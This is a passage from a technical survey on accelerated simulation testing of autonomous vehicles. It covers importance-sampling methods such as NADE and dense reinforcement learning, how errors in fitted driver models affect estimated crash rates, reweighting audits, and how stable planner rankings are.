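Estimating the injury rate takes almost the same amount of ordinary driving as estimating the crash rate, even though injuries are rarer. Zhao and colleagues weight each crash by the chance of a moderate or worse injury at its impact speed, instead of simulating injury as a separate yes-or-no event, so every crash contributes to the injury rate.

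### Altering one driver at a time in continuous traffic

Making every driver on a highway more dangerous would be very inefficient. Feng and colleagues use a known lower limit on the variance of a weighted estimate:

variance per test ≥ γ² · (e^D − 1)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q* and q, and it accumulates over all the decisions that q alters. A 13-second highway test contains about 780 decisions by background drivers. If each adds only 0.02 to D, the total is 15.6 and the variance is at least 6 million times γ². For a vehicle that crashes once in 6 million tests, sampling from q is then no better than plain simulation.

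Their naturalistic and adversarial driving environment (NADE) therefore alters at most one background vehicle at a time, and only when that vehicle could cause a crash. At each step, the simulation gives every possible action of every nearby vehicle a score called its criticality:

criticality = probability of the action under P × estimated chance that it leads to a crash

It adds up the scores for each vehicle and selects the one with the highest total. If that total is above a threshold, which can be zero, the vehicle's next action comes from an altered distribution:

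q(action) = ε · P(action) + (1 − ε) · criticality of the action / total criticality of the vehicle

All other vehicles continue to follow P. The constant ε sets the share of natural behaviour. The table below uses invented numbers and ε = 0.5.

| Action | P | Estimated crash chance | Criticality | q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | 0.4945 | 2 |
| Cut in with some room | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.0883 | 0.113 |
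| Cut in with almost no room | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.4172 | 0.0024 |

The natural share limits the weight of a single step to 1/ε, which is 2 here. The weight of a whole test is the product over all altered steps, so it can vary widely. If the most dangerous cut-in causes a crash at the first altered step, the weight is 0.0024. If the vehicle stays in its lane for nine altered steps and then makes the same cut-in and crashes, the weight is 2⁹ × 0.0024, or about 1.2. The second crash therefore counts 512 times as much as the first.

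Testers must estimate the crash chance in the score before testing begins. Feng and colleagues do this with a stand-in for the vehicle under test, built from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and the MOBIL lane-changing rule. For car following, they calculate the crash chance by reinforcement learning, which works back from simulated crashes to the actions that led to them. The calculation took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. For lane changes, they predict the stand-in's next move and look up the crash chance for the car-following situation that would result.

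In the 400-metre highway tests, the first vehicle needed about 500 times fewer tests than in plain simulation. The second, trained by reinforcement learning, needed 23,200 tests instead of 141 million, or about 6,000 times fewer. It crashed in 4.6% of the accelerated tests, and its weighted rate was one crash per 1.54 million miles, which implies an average weight of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ per crash.

The speed-up for the second vehicle is less certain than it looks. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with different values of ε, the average number of tests was between 2,270 and 9,400, well below the headline figure of 23,200. For the first vehicle, the averages were between 114,000 and 185,000, above the headline figure of 87,400. If none of these figures is a misprint, the number of tests needed to satisfy the stopping rule varies considerably between runs.

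### Learning the sampling distribution

The 2021 method chooses actions with a fixed formula. Two years later, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose q. Ordinary reinforcement learning had failed at the related task of making the vehicle crash as often as possible, because almost all the training data showed uneventful driving. Dense reinforcement learning removes the uneventful steps and joins the rest, so that training attributes a crash only to decisions that could have contributed to it. In the related task, it discarded 99.3% of steps.

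The reward for each training test is

r = −(1 if a crash occurs, otherwise 0) · [P(x) / q(x)] · [P(x) / q_b(x)]

where q is the distribution they want to improve and q_b is the one that generates the training tests. Averaged over tests from q_b, this equals −Σ P(x)² / q(x), summed over all traffic that leads to a crash. The sum is the part of the estimate's variance that depends on q, so a higher reward means a more precise estimate.

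Using q to generate the training tests gives a wrong answer. Suppose q has almost stopped producing one kind of crash. Each such crash would have a very large weight and a large penalty, but the training rarely includes one, so q is not corrected. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, this version of the training produced more and more crashes, yet the final estimate of the failure rate was too low. They avoided the problem by keeping q_b fixed throughout.

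On a two-lane highway, the trained q needed an average of 91,000 tests, compared with 190 million in plain simulation. In a simulated German roundabout, it needed 3,760 instead of 8.91 million. Both reduced the number of tests by a factor of more than 2,000. The highway environment also gave an accurate estimate for a second vehicle about 1,000 times faster, without retraining.

Reusing an environment does not always work this well. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) built q from a stand-in that drove more cautiously than the vehicle under test. The estimate did not reach the failure rate from plain simulation, because q produced too few tests of situations that the stand-in handled safely. An equal mixture of normal, aggressive and cautious stand-ins gave the correct rate for all three vehicles they tested.

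They then adjusted the mixture to each vehicle. They used a first round of 35,000 to 49,000 tests to estimate the vehicle's chances of crashing in critical situations, and chose the proportions that best matched those estimates. For the vehicle identical to one stand-in, the method gave that stand-in 95% of the mixture. Mixing the stand-ins had prevented the wrong answer and produced a speed-up of about 30. Adapting the mixture reduced the number of tests by a further 22% to 38%, for a total speed-up of about 45.

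### The Autoware test

Liu and colleagues used NADE to test Autoware.Universe in the simulated Mcity network. They had calibrated the background drivers' lapses of attention to crash records. Each test was one lap through intersections, roundabouts and an urban arterial road, and ended early if the vehicle crashed. From about 3,500 laps, they estimated a rate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles.

Autoware received the exact positions of all road users instead of having to detect them, so the estimate covers its decisions but not detection failures. In one recurring kind of crash, Autoware had priority in a roundabout and didn't respond to a driver about to enter until that driver was already in its path.

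A test limited to cut-ins would have missed this weakness. In a separate set of predefined encounters, Autoware had no collisions in 36 cut-in cases, each run three times. It collided in 46% of runs where a vehicle merged into a roundabout and in 71% of runs where an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane.

Acceleration also saves less time for such an unsafe system. At one crash every 332 miles, plain simulation would produce 41 crashes in about 13,600 miles, compared with about 13.7 million miles for a vehicle as safe as the average Michigan driver.

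The published formula for q, the altered distribution, contains an error. In Part I, Liu and colleagues give q as ε times the normalised criticality, with ε = 3,000 and no share for the natural distribution. These probabilities would add up to 3,000 instead of 1, so the simulation can't have used the formula as printed. Liu and colleagues say this value of ε follows the 2021 NADE paper, but that paper tested values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The 3,000 may be a factor by which they multiplied the probability of a lapse. A lapse with a natural probability of one in 100,000 would then occur in 3% of draws and have a weight of 1/3,000.

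The missing natural share matters more than the number. Without it, q can never produce, at a critical moment, an action that the stand-in scores as harmless, so the estimate would omit any crash that requires such an action. Their simulator, TeraSim, is open source, and its code should show which version they ran.

### Errors that slow the test and errors that change the answer

The fitted model enters an accelerated test in several places, and errors have different effects in each.

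| Use of the fitted model | Effect of an error |
|---|---|
| P in the importance weights | Changes the answer |
| Starting positions and unaltered vehicles, which follow P directly | Changes the answer |
| P in the criticality score | Slows convergence if q still covers every failure |
| Driver model as a stand-in for the vehicle under test | Slows convergence if q still covers every failure |

An error in P usually affects both the weights and the criticality score. Suppose the fitted probability of the most dangerous cut-in in the earlier table is 0.0001 instead of the true 0.001. Its share of the total criticality falls from five sixths to one third, so the simulation produces it less often, and each crash it causes gets a smaller weight. Testers underestimate the failure rate and see fewer of the crashes that might have made them suspicious.

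The Autoware test used the calibrated model of human drivers as the stand-in. The same fitted behaviour therefore determined how background vehicles moved, how much each crash counted and which situations appeared dangerous. A human driver will usually slow down for someone who enters a roundabout without priority, so the estimated chance of a crash is low. Autoware often didn't slow down, so the criticality score greatly understated the danger. The weights can correct for that if enough of these encounters occur in the simulation.

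### Actions with zero probability

No choice of q can make up for P giving an action zero probability, as in the earlier braking example. Suppose the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² once in 100,000 decisions on real roads, and the vehicle under test hits it in 10% of those cases. These crashes should add one per million decisions to the failure rate.

With the correct P, testers could make the car ahead brake this hard in 10,000 out of 100,000 simulated decisions. They would see about 1,000 crashes, each with a weight of 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001. These crashes contribute 1,000 × 0.0001 / 100,000 to the estimated crash rate, or one crash per million decisions, which is correct. If P gives zero probability to braking harder than 4 m/s², the same 1,000 crashes have a weight of zero and add nothing to the estimate. NADE wouldn't produce them at all, because the criticality of the action would be zero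 times 10%.

A zero in a table of recorded behaviour often means only that nobody took the action in a limited number of observations, although Feng and colleagues describe actions with zero probability as impossible. If 1,000 independent observations include no hard braking, its true probability could still be as high as 0.003 (the upper 95% limit), which is 300 times the value in this example. Logs sampled ten times a second contain far fewer independent observations than readings, so the real limit is higher.

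Testers can find out how much a zero probability in the fitted model might matter by including every physically possible action in the sampling distribution q. Suppose the model gives hard braking zero probability. If the vehicle handles hard braking safely, the missing probability hardly affects the result. If it crashes, the testers know which probability to investigate, and they can reweight the stored tests once they have a better value.

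### When q misses a kind of failure

Suppose a vehicle crashes in two kinds of situation, each causing one crash per million tests. The first kind is also dangerous for the stand-in, so q makes it common, and 4% of accelerated tests end in such a crash, each with a weight of 0.000025. The stand-in handles the second kind safely, so q leaves it at its natural frequency, and each crash has a weight of 1.

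In a run of 100,000 accelerated tests, there is a 90% chance that the second kind of crash never occurs. The estimate is then close to one per million, half the correct rate, with a 95% interval of only about 0.97 to 1.03. In about 9% of runs the second kind occurs once, and the estimate jumps to 11 per million. The estimates average two per million over many runs, so the method is unbiased, but the estimate from almost every run is far too low or far too high.

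The usual stopping rule makes an underestimate more likely. If the results contain only the first kind of crash, the half-width of the 80% confidence interval falls to 20% after about 1,000 tests, and testing stops. The chance of having seen the second kind by then is one in 1,000. Mixing some natural behaviour into q guarantees the right average over infinitely many runs, but it doesn't prevent this error in a run of practical length.

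### Checking the weights

Testers can detect some of these problems from the weights they have already stored. The average weight over all tests, including those without a crash, should be close to 1 if q can produce everything that P can:

average of P(x) / q(x) over tests from q = Σ P(x) = 1

This check is good at finding programming errors, such as calculating P from a network's raw probabilities while the simulation uses truncated ones. It also reveals when q leaves out a large part of ordinary traffic, but it can't reliably reveal when q leaves out a rare situation. In the invented cut-in example at the start, testers who drew only safe and tight cut-ins missed the very tight ones, which caused five sixths of the crashes. The average weight in their tests would be 0.999. Distinguishing that from 1 would take nearly 4 million tests, more than plain simulation needs to measure the failure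 rate.

In their earlier work on control variates, Yang and colleagues use a related property to make the estimate more precise. If q is a mixture of several distributions, the ratio of each one to the mixture also has an average of exactly 1. When the ratios in a run average more or less than 1, the run contains too many or too few tests of some kind, and a regression estimates how much this has shifted the failure rate. The method cut the number of tests needed about tenfold. It has the same limitation, since it can correct the balance only among crashes that appear in the results.

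A second quantity measures how many equally weighted crashes would give about the same precision:

effective number of crashes = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Both sums cover only the tests that ended in a crash. Suppose a run contains 100 crashes with a weight of 0.001 each and one with a weight of 0.1. The heavy crash supplies half the estimate, and the effective number of crashes is about four. Testers should replay the heaviest crashes individually and continue the run, because another heavy crash could change the result substantially. In the dense reinforcement learning test on the highway, 91,000 accelerated tests would contain about 292 crashes, while 190 million plain tests would contain about 30. Both reached the same precision, so the 292 crashes had an effective number of about 30.

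In the two-failure example, however, the effective number looks excellent. It is 4,000, because the 4,000 crashes of the first kind all have the same weight. Testers need different tests to find the second kind. They can rebuild q with a less capable stand-in, or with one that makes different mistakes, and compare the types of crash as well as the total rates. They can also run a plain simulation and count near misses, which are common enough to compare with those in the accelerated simulation. If a type of near miss appears in the plain simulation but hardly ever in the accelerated one, q probably produces too few of the crashes that go with it.

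None of these checks can detect an error in the fitted model P. If P makes every dangerous cut-in half as common as it is on the road, and safe driving correspondingly more common, the average weight is still 1. The weights of the resulting crashes are all halved, so the effective number of crashes is unchanged.

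## Measuring how much each modelling choice moves the failure rate

The stored tests can still show how much an error in P would matter. An audit changes one part of P to produce a credible alternative, P′, that fits the logs about as well, and then recalculates the failure rate. If developers calibrated P to crash records, they have to recalibrate P′ too, or the audit will compare a calibrated model with an uncalibrated one.

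### Listing the choices that define P

Auditors first list every choice behind P, including those that appear only in code or appendices. For each choice, they note a plausible alternative and whether the stored tests can be used for both.

| Choice | Possible alternative | Can auditors reuse the stored tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted parameter values | Refit to a different set of drivers | Yes |
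| Shape of the tail | A heavier tail that fits about as well | Only if q reached far enough |
| Gap and TTC independent | A joint distribution | Yes, if q covers the combinations |
| Smoothing of the logs | Weaker smoothing, then a refit | Usually |
| Miles per encounter | A corrected count | Yes, by rescaling the rate per mile |
| Limits on acceleration | Wider limits | No, unless q included the extra actions |
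| Top-k sampling | A larger k | No, unless q included the extra actions |
| Duration of a lane change | Four seconds instead of one | No |

Reweighting works when an alternative modelling choice changes only how often the traffic in a stored test occurs. If the alternative makes a lane change slower, the vehicle under test detects the other car earlier and may brake earlier, so the stored outcome no longer applies.

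### Reweighting the stored tests

The new estimate uses the old tests and the old outcomes:

γ′ ≈ (1/n) · Σ c(xᵢ) · P′(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the stored tests, and c is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Multiplying each old weight by P′/P gives the same result. Only the crashes contribute, so for each crash testers need to keep the starting state and every background driver's state and action, not just the outcome and total weight.

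The three crashes in the cross-entropy example had 1/TTC values of 1.05, 1.2 and 1.5, and P was exponential with a mean of 0.1 per second. Suppose a refit raises the mean to 0.105.

| 1/TTC | Old weight | P′/P | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.00112 | 1.57 | 0.00176 |
| 1.2 | 0.00034 | 1.69 | 0.00057 |
| 1.5 | 0.00003 | 1.95 | 0.00006 |

The weights add up to 0.00149 under P and 0.00239 under P′, an increase of 60%, compared with the exact increase of 61%. Three crashes are too few to estimate the failure rate well, but they give its relative change quite accurately because both estimates use the same crashes and most of the chance error cancels.

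Reweighting is unreliable when P′ allows traffic that q never produced, because the formula omits crashes in that traffic without warning. The estimated failure rate can even fall, since P′ gives less probability to the traffic that q did produce.

Reweighting also becomes unreliable when a few crashes dominate the estimate. Suppose a run contains 200 crashes of equal weight, and a heavier tail makes the traffic in two of them 100 times as likely. The estimated rate doubles, but half of it now comes from those two crashes. The effective number of crashes, recalculated with the new weights, drops from 200 to about 8. The auditors then know that the choice of tail matters, but they need new runs to measure how much.

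With step-by-step models, switching to P′ also brings unaltered vehicles back into the weight. In a NADE, these vehicles have a ratio P/q of 1 and so don't affect the weight, but under P′ each of their actions multiplies it by P′/P. Suppose every driver chooses between two common actions with equal probability, and P′ changes the split to 55–45. Over the 780 decisions in a 13-second highway test, this small change reduces the effective number of tests by a factor of about 2,300. Doubling the probability of a rare action from 0.001 to 0.002 reduces it only by a factor of 2.2. Auditors can therefore reweight existing tests for a change in rare behaviour, but often have to rerun them for a change in ordinary behaviour. Norden and colleagues note more generally that likelihood ratios become numerically unstable when a test has many dimensions. Leaving out drivers who are too far away to affect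 the outcome helps, since their ratios average 1.

Testers who expect an audit can draw half the tests from a q built for P and half from one built for P′. They then use the average of the two distributions as the denominator of every weight. Baik, Byon and Ko (2023), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulations with Uncertain Parametric Input Model*, also treat the fitted model as uncertain when they build the sampling distribution.

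### How sensitive the rate is to one parameter

For small changes, auditors don't need a P′ at all. Suppose P depends on a parameter θ, such as a mean or the probability of an action, and the outcome of a given test does not. Then

dγ/dθ = Σ c(x) · dP(x)/dθ = Σ c(x) · P(x) · d ln P(x)/dθ

because the derivative of ln P is the derivative of P divided by P. Dividing both sides by γ gives

d ln γ/dθ = Σ [c(x) · P(x) / γ] · d ln P(x)/dθ

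The term in square brackets is the share of all failures that come from traffic x. The relative change in the failure rate is therefore the average, over failures, of the derivative of ln P. In an accelerated test, auditors calculate this derivative for each crash and average the results using the importance weights. In *On the Impacts of Tail Model Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, Huang and Lam (2019) trace efficient methods for calculating such sensitivities to Nakayama's work in the 1990s.

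The exponential case shows how large the effect can be. If y is 1/TTC and λ its mean, then ln P(y) = −ln λ − y/λ. For a proportional change in λ, the derivative is

λ · d ln P/dλ = y/λ − 1

Suppose the vehicle crashes whenever y is more than ten times its mean, λ. An exponential distribution has the same shape above any limit, so in a crash y exceeds the limit by λ on average, which makes its average value 11λ. The sensitivity is 11 − 1 = 10, so a 1% error in the mean changes the failure rate by about 10%.

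By the straight-line estimate, a 5% error in the mean changes the failure rate by 50%. Because the curve bends upward, the exact changes differ by direction. Raising the mean by 5% increases the rate by 61%, from e^(−10) to e^(−10/1.05), and lowering it by 5% reduces the rate by 41%.

The same factor of about 10 determines how much data is needed to estimate the mean. With N independent cut-ins, the standard error of an exponential mean is 1/√N of the mean, so the standard error of the failure rate is about 10/√N of the rate. With 1,000 cut-ins that is 32%. Getting the 95% margin down to 10% takes about 38,400 cut-ins, or 290,000 miles at one cut-in every 7.64 miles. This margin assumes the distribution is exponential and doesn't include how much the failure rate would change under a different family.

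In a step-by-step model, the sensitivity to the probability p of a rare action is approximately

(average number of times the action occurs in a failure) − (number of times P predicts in the same situations)

If crashes contain two episodes of hard braking on average and P predicts almost none, making hard braking 10% more common raises the crash rate by about 20%. Liu and colleagues assume a sensitivity of 1 when they calibrate lapses of attention, which means that 10% more lapses would cause about 10% more crashes. If the simulated crashes contained 1.3 lapses on average, the increase would be about 13%.

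Sensitivities also help analysts decide what to measure next. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) uses them to identify the critical parameters in a model of accident rates and to focus data collection on those parameters. It does not resolve how to estimate the parameters reliably, although it predicts that data from manufacturers' fleets will settle some of them.

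### Errors that build up over many steps

Sensitivity grows with the number of decisions that lead to a crash. Suppose a crash requires 30 consecutive actions by another driver, which takes only three seconds in a model with ten decisions a second. If P gives each action 10% too little probability, the whole path gets

0.9³⁰ = 0.042

of its true probability. P therefore underweights that path about 24-fold. The effect on the total depends on how many crashes follow such paths. If half do, and P is right about the rest, the estimated crash rate is 48% too low.

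The signs of the errors matter more than their sizes. If the 30 errors were independent, with a typical size of 10% and random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the path's probability would typically be wrong by a factor of 1.7. But modelling choices tend to produce errors with the same sign, which accumulate. Heavy smoothing of the logs, for example, makes every step of a long, hard braking manoeuvre too unlikely.

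Checking each action separately takes too much data. To detect a 10% error at two standard errors, analysts need about 400 occurrences of the action. If drivers take that action once in 1,000 decisions, analysts need 400,000 independent decisions in the same situation.

Counting whole sequences is easier. Auditors can count how often drivers in the logs brake harder than 2 m/s² for three continuous seconds, then do the same over an equal distance of simulated driving. If the logs contain 240 such episodes and the simulation contains 10, the model produces too little sustained braking, even if all the comparisons of individual time steps look good.

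### When the logs don't reach the tail

Huang and Lam studied what happens when an analyst doesn't know the tail of a distribution. They calculated the probability that the sum of 20 or 30 independent random values exceeds a high limit. Cutting off the top 1% of each value's distribution reduced this probability at least tenfold in almost all cases.

They also replaced the true distribution with random samples from it, as an analyst does when simulating directly from recorded values. With a heavy-tailed distribution and 10,000 observations per dataset, the estimated probability was too low for all 100 datasets. With 100,000 observations, 92 of the 100 estimates were more than five orders of magnitude too low, and with a million, 75 still were. With a normal distribution, the estimates settled around the true probability as the samples grew.

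The difference comes from how the sum gets so large. With a light tail, many values are somewhat larger than usual, and ordinary data contain plenty of these. With a heavy tail, the sum is large because of a single enormous value, unlike anything in most datasets. Crashes probably happen both ways. The shape of the tail matters most when a single extreme action causes the crash, such as cutting in with half a second to spare. The small errors that multiply matter more when the crash comes at the end of 30 slightly unusual actions.

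*Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (Huang, Lam and Liu, 2024) extended these experiments. For a sum of ten values and a probability of about one in 100,000, it took about a million heavy-tailed observations to do as well as 1,000 light-tailed ones. Where tails may be heavy, the paper recommends a sample much larger than 1/p, where p is the probability of the rare event. *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample size on the order of 1/p for estimates that assume nothing about the distribution. For a vehicle that crashes in 0.74 of every million cut-ins, 1/p is 1.35 million cut-ins, nearly eight times as many as the Ann Arbor logs contain.

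Resampling the data can't produce a value beyond the largest one recorded, and Huang, Lam and Liu found that intervals based on resampling vastly understate the uncertainty when the tail is heavy. Adding a fitted Pareto tail helped but introduced a bias, because the true tail was only approximately Pareto. Estimates of tail heaviness identified the cases in which the intervals were unreliable. An audit therefore needs to try alternative tail shapes as well as resampled parameters.

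### Testing on drivers, sites and near misses left out of the fit

Held-out data show which alternatives are credible, provided the split leaves out whole drivers or whole sites.

The parameters Chen and colleagues fitted to the six highD sites show how much sites can differ. The table gives the share of accelerations more than 5 and more than 15 predicted standard deviations from the mean, calculated from their power law.

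| highD site | Beyond 5 | Beyond 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.010% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 0.34% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 0.042% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 0.034% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 0.26% |

All six sites are on German motorways near Cologne. Even so, a model fitted at site 1 and used at site 2 would underestimate the frequency of deviations beyond 5 by a factor of six, and of those beyond 15 by a factor of over 30. Part of the difference between sites is probably noise, since few observations determine the far tail. The neural network may also predict the spread of accelerations better at some sites than at others. Either explanation is a problem for someone with data from only one site.

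The tail ratio (the observed share divided by the predicted share) is almost the same for sites 5 and 6 at a distance of 5 from the mean, but differs nearly eightfold at 15. Auditors should therefore report it at several distances, alongside the overall likelihood, which mostly measures how well the model fits ordinary driving. They should also report it for each site, because an average can hide large errors. Chen and colleagues' power law has an average ratio of 0.88 across their datasets, but two sites with ratios of 0.2 and 1.6 would average 0.9 even though both are far from 1, the ratio for a correct prediction.

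Near misses test the model in situations closer to a crash. Suppose a model predicts 40 near misses among 20 held-out drivers, and the logs contain 60. If one driver had 25 of them, the other 19 had 35, close to the 38 the model predicts for them. The model then describes most drivers well but includes none like the one with 25. Auditors should resample whole drivers instead of single events to get a realistic margin of error.

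A model can pass all of these tests and still react wrongly to the vehicle under test. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) separates the goal of matching the statistics of real traffic from the goal of producing plausible reactions to whatever the tested vehicle does. Logs of human drivers around autonomous vehicles provide some evidence of which reactions are plausible, for example when the car ahead brakes for no visible reason.

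The choice of which road users to score also matters. The Waymo simulation challenge evaluates only some of the road users in a scene and can leave out others that influence the recording vehicle. When *Beyond Simulation* (2025) added the missing ones, some scenes turned out to be less well simulated than they had seemed.

### Studies that changed the driver model

The choice of driver model matters more when the outcome depends on how the driver responds. Bärgman, Åkerberg Boda and Dozza (2017), in *Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes*, simulated 34 rear-end crashes from SHRP2, an American naturalistic driving study, and tested two safety systems with several driver models. A collision warning works only if the driver responds, and the estimated share of crashes it avoided differed greatly between models built on different ideas but only slightly between similar ones. The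 estimate for automatic emergency braking hardly changed, because the system brakes on its own.

This suggests that when testing an autonomous vehicle, the driver model matters most where a background driver has the last chance to prevent a crash. For example, if the vehicle under test brakes hard, whether a rear-end crash follows depends on how the driver behind reacts. Auditors should therefore report sensitivities separately for each type of crash. The study also suggests that changing a few parameters within one model is a weak test of sensitivity, because similar models gave similar results.

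*Evaluation of adaptive sampling methods in scenario generation for virtual safety impact* (Yang, Imberg and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset that is nearly ideal for reweighting. The dataset covers 44 rear-end crashes, each simulated with every combination of 67 glance lengths and 15 levels of maximum braking, with and without an automatic brake, for a total of 88,440 simulations. The brake prevented 84.5% of the simulated crashes.

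In this dataset, P is the set of probabilities assigned to the combinations, and anyone can change them without rerunning anything. For example, under P, drivers have an 85.4% chance of watching the road when danger appears. If the true figure were 80%, glances away and the crashes they cause would be 37% more common. The grid covers any alternative P with glances up to 6.6 seconds and maximum braking between 3.75 and 10.25 m/s².

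Two other choices should be tested in the same way. Yang and colleagues assume that glance length and braking strength are independent, citing a lack of evidence for a correlation. They also give each of the 44 original crashes equal weight, although the simulated driver's chance of crashing ranges from 0.04% in one to 100% in another. Equal weights are reasonable if each recorded crash represents the same number of crashes on the road. Weighting each original crash by the simulated driver's chance of crashing would instead give the first 1/2,500 the weight of the second.

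### Whether the ranking of two vehicles is more stable

Comparing two vehicles in the same traffic removes some of the error in P. Suppose vehicle A crashes when 1/TTC exceeds ten times its mean and vehicle B crashes when it exceeds nine times the mean. B then crashes 2.72 times as often as A. If the mean is 5% higher and the crash thresholds stay fixed, A's crash rate rises by 61% and B's by 54%, but the ratio of B's rate to A's falls only to 2.59. The errors nearly cancel because both vehicles fail in the same kind of traffic.

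They don't cancel when the vehicles have different weaknesses. In the invented case below, vehicle A responds poorly to hard braking and vehicle B to tight cut-ins.

| | Hard braking | Tight cut-ins | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events per million miles under P | 5 | 20 | |
| A's chance of a crash | 20% | 2% | 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4 |
| B's chance of a crash | 5% | 10% | 0.25 + 2.0 = 2.25 |

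A looks clearly safer under P, but if hard braking is four times as common as P assumes, A has 4.4 crashes per million miles and B has 3.0, so B is safer. Their crash rates are equal when hard braking is 2.1 times as common as P assumes, and uncertainty of that size is normal for a rare action.

If A had the lower chance of a crash in both columns, no change in how often the events occur could reverse the ranking. Auditors can therefore check how stable a ranking is by comparing the vehicles separately on each type of event. If one vehicle is better on some types and worse on others, the ranking depends on P.

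Experiments with planners, the software that chooses the vehicle's path, show both patterns. *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2024) ran 64 planners in replayed traffic and in traffic from four learned models. It distinguishes using a simulator to choose the best planner from using it to estimate that planner's actual performance. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.91 to 0.96 between learned models and about 0.86 between a learned model and replay. Average scores differed by 0.4 to 1.0 points between learned models and by about 10 points between a learned model and replay.

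The ranking therefore changed much less than the scores did, but if the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.86 still means that about one in six pairs of planners swaps order. The 64 planners also ranged from good to bad by design, which makes them easier to rank than two release candidates of similar quality.

Other studies found that changing the simulated traffic can reverse the ranking of well-known planners. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM traffic in nuPlan, a widely used planning benchmark, with a learned model. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested five planners in eight kinds of traffic, using scenes from the Waymo dataset. Both included PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, which the table compares with a learned planner from each study. The scores combine safety with progress or comfort, and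 higher is better.

| Scenes | Traffic | PDM-Closed | Learned planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, random | IDM | 91.6 | 83.2 |
| nuPlan, random | Learned | 90.6 | 88.5 |
| nuPlan, hard | IDM | 75.2 | 68.8 |
| nuPlan, hard | Learned | 67.3 | 75.7 |
| Waymo, random | IDM | 63.9 | 58.1 |
| Waymo, random | Aggressive | 55.4 | 58.0 |
| Waymo, random | Cautious | 47.7 | 52.3 |
| Waymo, interactive | IDM | 24.1 | 45.1 |
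| Waymo, interactive | Cautious | 8.4 | 40.1 |

The ranking changed with the kind of traffic in the hard nuPlan scenes and the random Waymo scenes. PDM-Closed stayed ahead in the random nuPlan scenes, and the learned planner led in all eight kinds of traffic in the interactive Waymo scenes. The order also held in *MDG* (2025), where PDM-Closed led the learned planner from the nuPlan rows by 3 points in replayed traffic and 9 in IDM traffic.

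These reversals don't show which planner is safer, because in both studies the learned planner may have had an advantage from traffic generated by a model similar to it. Distelzweig and colleagues trained their learned planner against copies of itself and trained the aggressive and cautious drivers in much the same way. In nuPlan-R, the planner and the traffic model are both diffusion models.

The scoring rules are another choice. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) finds that some rules reward closeness to the recorded human path, which disadvantages planners that don't imitate people, even in IDM traffic. It suggests that this explains part of the score shifts in studies that change the traffic. A crash rate avoids this problem because a crash is defined without reference to the recording. None of these studies measured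 how the ranking of crash rates changes, so testers who compare two vehicles have to reweight both sets of tests themselves.

### A template for reporting

Some researchers already report results for several traffic models. For example, *Driving is a Game* (2025) evaluates planners in replayed, IDM and learned traffic. A crash-rate report should similarly compare results for every modelling choice that could change the rate, in a table with one row per choice.

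The example below is for an imaginary vehicle that crashes whenever the time to collision (TTC) is under one second. The baseline models 1/TTC as exponential with a mean of 0.1 per second and assumes one closing cut-in every 7.64 miles. The alternatives are invented, but the rates follow from them.

| Choice made | Alternative tried | Method | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | – | 5.9 |
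| Mean of 0.100 | Mean of 0.105 | Reweighting | 9.6 |
| All cars pooled | Each half of the cars fitted separately (means of 0.097 and 0.103) | Reweighting | 4.4 and 8.0 |
| Exponential tail | Pareto tail, shape 0.1, same mean | New runs | 74 |
| Camera recorded every cut-in | Camera missed one in ten | Rescaling | 6.6 |
| Other car holds its speed | Not tried | Needs new runs | Unknown |

The report should also give the effective number of crashes behind each rate and the tail ratios on held-out data, so that readers can judge how credible each alternative is. In the row for the two halves of the fleet, for example, each half has about 87,000 cut-ins. Chance would rarely produce means as far apart as 0.097 and 0.103 with that much data, so the cars or their drivers probably differ. The table includes an untested assumption in its last row because that assumption could matter more than any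 of the tested ones.

Changing one choice at a time can miss combined effects. Raising the mean by 5% increases the crash rate by 61% with the exponential tail, but by only 29%, to 96 per million miles, with the Pareto tail. Multiplying the separate effects of switching to the Pareto tail and raising the mean would give 120. Auditors should therefore test the most influential alternatives together as well as separately.
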